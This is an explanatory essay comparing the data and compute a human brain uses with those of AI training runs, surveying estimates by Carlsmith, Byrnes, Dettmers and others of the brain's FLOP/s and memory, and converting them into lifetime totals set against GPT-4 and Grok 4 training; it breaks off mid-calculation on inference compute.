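# Does human-like intelligence need far more compute than machine learning, and does the brain's parallelism explain the difference?

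## The question and the quantities it compares

People learn language, driving and most other skills from far less material than the artificial neural networks that now do comparable things. By the age of twelve, a child has heard on the order of 100 million words. A leading language model, a program that learns by predicting the next piece of a text, trains on tens of trillions of tokens (units of text that average about three quarters of an English word), which is well over 100,000 times as many words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) extends the count to adulthood. Assuming that a person hears and reads roughly 2,000 words an hour, he estimates a total of some 200 million tokens, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a model, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. That holds at the top of his range, but for a model trained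 on ten trillion tokens the factor is 50,000.

Some writers infer from this contrast that there is an undiscovered way of building AI that needs much less compute. Others infer that human-level AI is a long way off, or that the gap mostly disappears once the comparison is fair. A second puzzle concerns how much the brain computes. Estimates differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the higher ones suggest that a machine equal to the brain would need a very large amount of compute. Since the brain has about 100 trillion connections working side by side, its parallelism seems a natural explanation for this requirement. Both lines of reasoning tend to conflate quantities that can differ.

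### Synapses, parameters and FLOP

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and, when their combined strength is high enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron's spikes affect another neuron, and many synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. An artificial neural network is loosely based on this structure. Its connections are numbers that multiply the signals passing through them. These numbers are called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the network's output.

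People therefore often count one synapse as one parameter. By that count, Patel's figure of about 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model is a twentieth of a brain. This is a convention, and people who know the literature depart from it in both directions. Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that many readers take neuroscience to imply thousands of parameters per synapse. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, guesses that all of an adult's synapses hold at most about 100 gigabytes of information, after first guessing 10. Even 100 gigabytes is only about a hundredth of a bit per synapse, while a parameter usually takes up several bits.

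Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on a decimal number. FLOP measure the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measure the rate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming graphics card Byrnes uses for comparison, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day. The brain does no decimal arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for it is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do each second to reproduce whatever matters in the signalling between neurons. Byrnes estimates at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and others give figures orders of magnitude higher.

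### Training and running

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a system. Running compute is what the system needs when it is used afterwards, measured in FLOP/s or in FLOP per word produced. The human brain learns and works at about the same speed, so the ratio of a person's training compute to a year of running compute is roughly their age in years. Byrnes says that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer then uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites an estimate by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolated from language models, that puts the same ratio at several hundred million. The two ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.

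The statement "human-like intelligence needs more compute" contains two claims. The first is that running a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person would take more FLOP/s than present models use. The second is that training such a system would take more FLOP than the largest training runs so far. Either could be true without the other. A measurement of brain activity gives fairly direct evidence about the first claim. It gives evidence about the second only when multiplied by the length of a childhood, and only if most of the learning happens in childhood rather than earlier, through evolution.

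The economics also differ. A laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, which in Patel's account means billions of sessions. A learning method far too inefficient for a person, who has only one career in which to use what they learn, can therefore still be profitable in a machine. Running costs, by contrast, recur for each copy and each hour it runs.

### Frugal in data, wasteful in compute

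A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data or experience to reach a given level of skill, and compute-efficient if it needs few operations to reach that level. It can be very efficient in one sense and very inefficient in the other, as an invented puzzle shows.

Suppose a panel of 20 switches controls a lamp, which lights whenever an odd number of switches in a secret group are on. A learner has to find the group from demonstrations, each showing a random setting of the switches and whether the lamp is lit. There are 2²⁰ possible groups, about a million. One learner lists them all and crosses out those that each demonstration contradicts. Each demonstration removes about half of the remaining groups, so a little over 20 are enough, which is close to the fewest any learner could need. But the learner makes about two million checks, or some 40 million elementary steps if each check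 runs through all the switches.

A second learner treats each demonstration as an equation with 20 unknowns, which represent whether each switch is in the group, and solves the equations by elimination, as pupils do in school. It needs the same twenty-odd demonstrations as the first learner but takes only about ten thousand steps, so it is thousands of times more compute-efficient without being more sample-efficient.

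Both learners need few demonstrations because they knew from the start that the rule has the form "an odd number in a secret group". What a learner knows or assumes before it meets a task is its prior. Without this prior, any setting might do anything to the lamp, so demonstrations would give no information about the settings not yet shown, and the learner would have to see all million of them. A comparison of sample efficiency therefore means little until we know each side's prior, and the twelve-year-old started with a good deal of prior knowledge.

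Solomonoff induction is an extreme theoretical case of the first learner. This idealised method weighs every hypothesis a computer program could express, and it learns from very little data but needs infinite computation. Model-based reinforcement learning is an example of a milder, practical case. A system learns to predict its environment and then practises on its own predictions, which reduces the real experience it needs but requires extra computation. Much of the disagreement among writers on this subject is about whether the brain resembles the learner with the list or the learner with the equations.

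### The two claims

The first claim is that some learning procedure, starting with no more than a newborn has, could reach adult human competence from only about a lifetime's worth of experience and with far fewer FLOP than today's largest training runs use. People show that this much experience can be enough, though how well this supports the claim depends on what a newborn starts with. They show that so few FLOP can be enough only if the brain's own total is that small, which depends on how brain activity is converted into FLOP, and that conversion is disputed.

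The second claim is that matching the brain on computers takes so much compute because neural tissue is massively parallel. This assumes that the compute requirement is high, which Byrnes, for one, denies. The claim also has at least three meanings, which do not all support the same conclusion.

### What parallelism could explain

In its simplest form, the argument is that each synapse is slow, but 100 trillion of them together do an enormous amount of work every second. Byrnes, revising an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith, estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses per second. At the lower figure, the average synapse passes on a spike once every ten seconds, so the synapses can all work at once but usually don't. Parallelism doesn't add to the total, since a machine with a thousandth as many parts, each a thousand times faster, could carry out the same operations in the same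 time. If matching the brain takes a lot of compute in this sense, it is because the total number of operations is large, and parallelism is just how slow parts complete them in time. Computers use parallelism too. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most current AI, is fast because it has thousands of arithmetic units working side by side.

Another argument starts from the slowness of neurons. A neuron takes milliseconds to respond, so a person who reacts within half a second has time for perhaps a hundred such steps in a row, while a GPU has time for about a billion. The brain must therefore use methods that do many operations at once and few in sequence, even where a long chain of small steps would need fewer operations in total. Computer scientists call the total number of operations in a computation its work, and the longest chain of operations that have to wait for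 one another its depth. One way to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million is to compare it with every entry simultaneously, which takes a million comparisons in a single round. Another is to open the list in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons in 20 rounds. A system with slow components and little time may have to use the first method, even though it takes far more work.

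Byrnes sees an example of this in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that holds about four fifths of its neurons. He thinks the whole structure is a workaround for slow signals, so a computer would not need it. That is his interpretation of a much-debated organ. The cerebellum also has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons, so leaving it out would save less computation than its neuron count suggests. Still, if slow neurons do push the brain into wasteful methods, then a count of the brain's operations overstates what a computer needs to match it, whereas the argument from quantity implies that matching it takes a lot of compute.

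Hardware can also differ in how efficiently it performs the same number of operations. A GPU keeps a network's parameters in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units to use them. The limit this sets is known as the memory bottleneck, or von Neumann bottleneck. Jacob Cannell, an engineer whom Byrnes quotes at length, says the GPUs of 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes from memory in that time, so they had to use each byte about a thousand times to stay fully busy. A synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place. Neuromorphic hardware is designed to copy this by keeping memory and computation together.

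A reply to Byrnes's essay, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, points out that his gaming card reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or more only in dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number in a large table, while the brain's synaptic events are sparse and scattered. Two systems with equal FLOP/s on paper could therefore differ greatly in how much they accomplish per joule or per dollar. Byrnes thinks memory traffic would not be the obstacle because an adult stores so little information. Whoever is right, this version of the parallelism argument is about energy and money, and is not a reason to think intelligence should take more FLOP.

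Parallelism may also increase the amount of data that machines need. To keep thousands of chips busy, a developer has the network process a large batch of training examples together and only then update its parameters. The network therefore can't apply what it would have learned from one example to the others in the same batch. A person gets one stream of experience and can learn from each moment before the next arrives. If large batches waste many examples, they cause some of the data gap between machines and people, and a slower, more serial training run would shrink it.

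### Where the main writers stand

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes there is an undiscovered algorithm that needs much less compute. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run, at human speed, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the general competence of a person) as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. A human upbringing takes about 20 times as much computation as a year's work. If the same ratio held for an AGI, training one from scratch would not need a data centre either.

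Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks something fundamental is missing, and therefore expects AGI to take a long time. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists data efficiency among six such problems, says that language models have made no progress on any of them, and holds that AGI is as far away as their solutions. The two positions are compatible, because a missing idea could be hard to find but need little compute to use.

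In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche disputes the premise. He argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparison, because a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already had nearly two decades of other training. He grants that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but doubts that they will look exotic and expects them to need more compute. Patel finds such corrections less convincing. He points to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. He takes these laws to imply that even unlimited size would cut the data requirement only about tenfold, and concludes that people are on an entirely different scaling curve.

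In Cannell's view, as Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel summarizes it in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, physics prevents anything from beating the brain on speed, energy efficiency or memory bandwidth without doing worse on another of the three. Even so, Cannell's estimate, as Byrnes reports it, is that training an AGI would take only about a thousand GPUs, needed more for their memory than for their arithmetic.

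Branwen suspects that the difference lies in how brains train. He proposes that they are extremely large networks for the little data they receive, and that they learn at a very high learning rate, so each example changes the connections a lot. Such a network would perform poorly for most of its training, memorise little, and end up generalising well. He thinks it increasingly plausible that people learn with less total compute than large models, as well as less data. He gives the proposal a confidence label of "unlikely".

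## Estimates of the brain's computing from neuroscience

Branwen suspects that people learn with less total compute than machines. Whether that is true depends on how many FLOP/s a brain is equivalent to, which no instrument measures. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons at once. They also don't know what task most circuits away from the senses and muscles perform, so it is hard to say what a model of those circuits could leave out. Researchers had mapped the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but in 2020 no simulation yet behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

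Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists these gaps before giving its estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted the figure for its AI forecasts. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. All four estimate the compute needed to perform these tasks, not the compute needed to train a system to do them.

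### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the signals that cells send one another. Many processes inside a neuron never affect the signals it sends, so a model can leave them out and still match what the brain does.

An adult brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by most estimates. The rate at which spikes arrive at each synapse is less certain. Many earlier estimates used around 100 a second, which Carlsmith thinks is too high, mainly because spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire about 0.16 times a second on average, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes may be more likely to pick up active neurons.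 By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

When a spike arrives, the simplest model adds the synapse's strength to the electrical potential of the receiving neuron. That is one addition, so one FLOP. Real synapses are more complicated. Their effect changes over some milliseconds, for example, and Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, budgets 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith takes 100 FLOP as his upper figure, to cover that and some things he may have missed. The lowest and highest values then give:

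10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. This can add significantly to the total, even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because the calculation counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, while a model neuron may need an update every millisecond. By Eugene Izhikevich's count, a simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks how different ions flow through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both totals are within Carlsmith's range, but even the lower one is well above the bottom of it.

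Carlsmith expects learning to fit as well, partly because it involves slower processes, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little compute because most of them are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes.

The estimate depends on whether a program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives or at every time step. If it has to update all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, it performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. Using the same method, a computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reaches 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, from 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each.

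The amount of biological detail the model has to include matters even more. In a 2008 study of brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings in software), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, the consensus seemed to be that the necessary detail lay somewhere between levels requiring 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that the workshop attracted a particular kind of expert. Emulation is also a stricter aim than his, since he only wants the model to do what a brain can do.

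### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Researchers can estimate the brain's computing without modelling neurons by finding a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, estimating how much computation that job takes, and scaling up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. He took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion, which he estimated would take 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

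But the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to the light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output spikes need far more arithmetic than Moravec estimated. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of his research, Carlsmith estimates that they need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He gives these figures little weight because the networks may well be larger than necessary, and because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience.

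Carlsmith tries the same with the visual cortex, using an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so running it at that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumes that fully matching people at this task would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task then uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls his values for the two assumptions "very made-up", and treats the result only as weak evidence that his count of spikes isn't much too low.

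### Limits from energy and communication

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10²¹ if each erased eight.

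This method limits the FLOP a computer needs only if we add the premise that matching the brain takes no more FLOP than the number of bits the brain has enough energy to erase. The premise is needed because the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP, and in theory a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP than this limit. Byrnes supports their view by pointing out that a spike uses energy all the way along an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, but only moves a bit from one place to another.

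The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputing benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), in which a machine searches a large random network of linked points. It counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link traversed. If the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, it performs at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer on the benchmark in late 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, so one that matched the brain's communication would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

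AI Impacts regards this estimate as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation. But it starts from the same product of synapses and firing rates as the mechanistic method and differs mainly in the multiplier, which is 500 to 600 instead of 1 to 100. That multiplier reflects how engineers balance supercomputers rather than anything about neurons. In a looser comparison, Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged the brain's communication to be no better than that of a single V100, a data-centre GPU that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This would suggest that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less is enough for the brain. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

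Taking the four methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10%. These two figures are six orders of magnitude apart. He finds the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thinks the reasons for going below it are stronger than the reasons for going above it. He also warns that the experts he happened to consult may have leaned towards low estimates.

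### Why Byrnes goes lower

Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's multiplication and uses the low end of the range for nearly every factor. He traces the count of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treats all neurons like the cortex's pyramidal cells, which have thousands of synapses each. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better guess. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and contribute little to an average over synapses.

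Byrnes thinks one FLOP is enough for the arithmetic at each synapse, and may be more than is needed. He cites a model of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. In a simplified version of that model, a dendrite produces a small spike of its own if about ten neighbouring synapses are active together, and any such cluster can trigger it. In Byrnes's words, "it's basically just some ANDs and ORs", which a computer could handle with much less than one FLOP per synapse.

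Byrnes also argues that counting spikes gives a very misleading estimate of the computation the brain's algorithm needs. By analogy, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them, which takes orders of magnitude more work. Counting the simulated calculator's switching events would give a fair idea of the computation needed for the simulation, but a very misleading one of the computation needed for multiplication.

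In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to emulate it perfectly in software struggled to run its games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock speed a thousand times higher. Less faithful emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

By analogy, Byrnes would divide the brain's figure by something like 100 to estimate the compute needed by someone who understands the algorithm and writes it sensibly for a computer chip. He admits he has no justification for the number. Dividing his 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events by 100 would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, which is why he calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound.

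His estimate may depend on that discount more than he acknowledges. His multiplication has no separate term for firing decisions, and by Izhikevich's figures 10¹¹ integrate-and-fire neurons alone would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times his bound. The console is also an easier case than the brain, because people designed it and a programmer can find out what it computes, which no one can yet do for the brain. Byrnes puts a version of this worry at the top of his list of doubts, that AI researchers might fail to find some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with larger machines.

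### How complicated one neuron is

Most people who give higher estimates think a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. The best-known evidence is a 2021 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell, then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. They needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate the model well. In a 2020 draft of the study, a seven-layer network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. The model seems hard to imitate partly because of NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose effects last unusually long. Carlsmith notes that a brain built from such networks could need about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or some 10¹⁰ for each neuron.

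However, these networks imitate a model of a neuron, and neuroscientists aren't sure how faithful such models are. Random inputs may also put the cell through patterns that never occur in a living brain. In a 2018 study that Carlsmith lists, Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a model of a different pyramidal cell the kind of input it would get in a living animal. They predicted the model cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy using a far simpler formula, which adds up the inputs and then applies a single nonlinear step. The calculator argument applies here too, since a network that copies every spike of a neuron may do much more than the neuron's role in the brain requires.

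A simple neuron model with 90% accuracy may still miss something important. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Until researchers know what neurons are for, they can't tell whether the activity a simple model gets wrong is noise or information the brain uses.

Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total in a 2015 blog post. He cited 2013 recordings suggesting that spikes inside the dendrites play an important part in processing information, and argued that a single neuron therefore does about as much computing as a small convolutional network, the kind used to recognise images. He represented a neuron's dendrites by filters, tables of weights that cover the branches and several moments in time, rather than counting one operation per spike. The filter has 3 × 4 × 5 entries for a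 granule cell, the tiny neuron that makes up most of the cerebellum, and about 10 × 1,000 × 5 for a Purkinje cell, the large neuron that granule cells feed into. His total for the brain is 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he regards as a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation and most of the chemistry inside the cell.

Dettmers's estimate is a lower bound only on the compute needed to simulate brain tissue. Dettmers attributes almost all of that computation to the cerebellum. If Byrnes is right that the cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, most of the estimated computation goes to that workaround. Dettmers, however, considers the cerebellum crucial for abstract thinking.

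He also calls it arrogant to object that better algorithms could manage with less. He argues that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily, and that people who don't understand how the brain learns can't promise to improve on it. Carlsmith points out constraints on evolution that weaken this argument. Evolution had to work with slow and unreliable parts, a limited genome and a skull of limited size, and it could never start again from scratch. The best design under those constraints need not be the one that takes the fewest FLOP on a computer. Byrnes adds that very little human evolution has taken place since people began to do science.

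Other estimates fall between these extremes. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions within dendrites and reached an upper estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. The researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad") argued in a reply to Byrnes for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ synapses.

### How much the brain stores

A machine that matches the brain also has to store what the brain has learned. Byrnes first estimated that this would take 10 gigabytes, based on a comparison with language models. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that such a model also stores, like grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would take up perhaps 100 gigabytes when compressed, and he supposed that it holds a hundred times as much of this material as any person does.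 That implies about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 for all of it. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second would need 25 years to fill 10 gigabytes, and he thought even that rate rather high.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit on the brain's memory to about 100 gigabytes because of memory savants. One of them, Kim Peek, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books would take up about 3 gigabytes if Peek's brain compressed it well. But he could also memorise phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows whether he remembered what the pages looked like too.

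Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* estimates that each synapse could hold roughly 5 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 60 terabytes, some 600 times Byrnes's revised limit. The 5-bit figure is based on measurements of synapse size. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* reports that the largest synapses are 60 times the size of the smallest, and that differences of as little as 8% are meaningful. That allows about 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26). A later study with a more precise method found 4.1 to 4.6 bits, according to Live Science's *The brain can store nearly 10 times more data than previously thought*, but its data came from a very small area of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. Some of the research that Carlsmith cites suggests that a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths, which is one bit. The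 psychologist Paul Reber says in Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* that it is almost impossible to quantify the information in a whole brain.

Both figures could be right, because the amount of information synapses can store is different from the amount a person has learned. If a thousand synapses have to change together for a person to learn one fact, they hold far less information than they could if each changed independently. In Byrnes's clearest example, a convolutional network learns once how to detect an edge and uses the same parameters all over the image, whereas the visual cortex consists of perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches that each have to learn it separately.

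Whether a computer could manage with the compact version is disputed. Cannell's objection, as Byrnes understands it, is that compressing memory increases the amount of computation needed. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 is compact and yet doesn't seem to need more computation. If language takes up a tenth of a brain that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that a roughly comparable step in GPT-3 takes a tenth of that. A reply to his essay corrects the GPT-3 figure to 8 × 10¹¹ and points out that if the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the thought takes only 3 × 10¹¹. The uncertainty about the brain is larger than the difference between the brain and GPT-3 that the comparison is meant to measure.

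Spare capacity may also be useful for learning. Byrnes came to think that a learner needs room to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until the evidence favours one, and can discard most of them afterwards. If so, a machine that learns as people do might need much more memory while learning than it needs to store what it has learned.

### Enough and the minimum

Carlsmith compares his task to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, but a good engineer might need far fewer. In the same way, a sound count of the brain's operations gives an amount of computing that would be enough with the right software, but the minimum could be far lower.

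For some tasks, the brain clearly uses more computation than necessary. By Byrnes's rough figures, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano, who compared chess programs with insect brains, thinks a system no more sophisticated than a crow's brain, but designed for science, might conceivably outdo people at it. He also expects that some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain does them about as efficiently as anything could. For those tasks, a count of the brain's operations would be close to the minimum computation needed.

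The amount of computing that is enough in principle is also a poor guide to how much engineers will use. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AI on a par with people would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run five years after it was first demonstrated. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's bound. He suspects that the forecasters expected larger versions of existing systems and no important new algorithms. If so, their forecast could be right about the machines people build even if his bound is right about what would have been enough. Current AI gets software of this kind through training, which can take far more computing than running it once. Training ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith uses as an example, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times what the network needs to classify one picture.

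## Compute in a human lifetime and in a training run

To compare the brain with a training run, we have to turn its rate into a total. Thirty years last about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or roughly 10⁹. If we take Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the central estimate of the brain's rate, the total by the age of 30 is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Total lifetime compute depends far less on the exact number of years counted than on the brain's rate of computation. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, but counting only the first 15 years just halves the total. Carlsmith's plausible range for the rate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which makes the total uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

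The total also includes compute the brain used for everything else it did in those years, such as maintaining balance. A brain learns and works at the same time, so nobody can say which part of its activity was training. If much of that activity contributed nothing to learning, learning alone took less compute than the total.

### Lifetimes and training runs

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run in its database was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the central rate, the two runs used as much compute as about 21 and 500 human lifetimes.

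Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data when a model's developers publish enough detail. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to pass the token through the network and four to work out how each parameter should change. For GPT-4, Epoch used the training hardware and the length of the run instead, and it labels the result low-precision. Where it lacks even that information, it infers the compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

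No reliable estimate of training compute seems to exist for the closed models of 2026, because their developers keep the details private. In the second half of that year, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs of 2026 took around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

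| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,100 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 210 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 21 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.21 | 5 |

A lifetime takes more compute than Grok 4's training only if the brain performs more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of that training run divided by a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds. Carlsmith's plausible range lies below that threshold. Kurzweil's upper estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ lie above it, and Dettmers's would make a lifetime equal to 2,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's. For GPT-4 the threshold is only about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so a lifetime could take more or less compute than that model's training. If the training runs of 2026 were larger than Grok 4's, the threshold for them is higher.

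Training runs passed the central estimate of the compute in a human lifetime only recently. The most compute-intensive run of 2019 trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and used about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of that estimate. Within six years, the largest run used 500 times the estimate.

But a lifetime and a training run produce different abilities. A language model knows more facts and languages than any one person, but still falls short of people in other ways. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. Building a machine that fully matched an adult with the same methods might therefore take a larger training run than any so far.

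More total compute also does not reliably produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made.

### More to run, less to train

For running, the comparison comes out the other way. To produce a token, a language model performs about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and those are the active ones.) A model with 10¹¹ active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second therefore needs:

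2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

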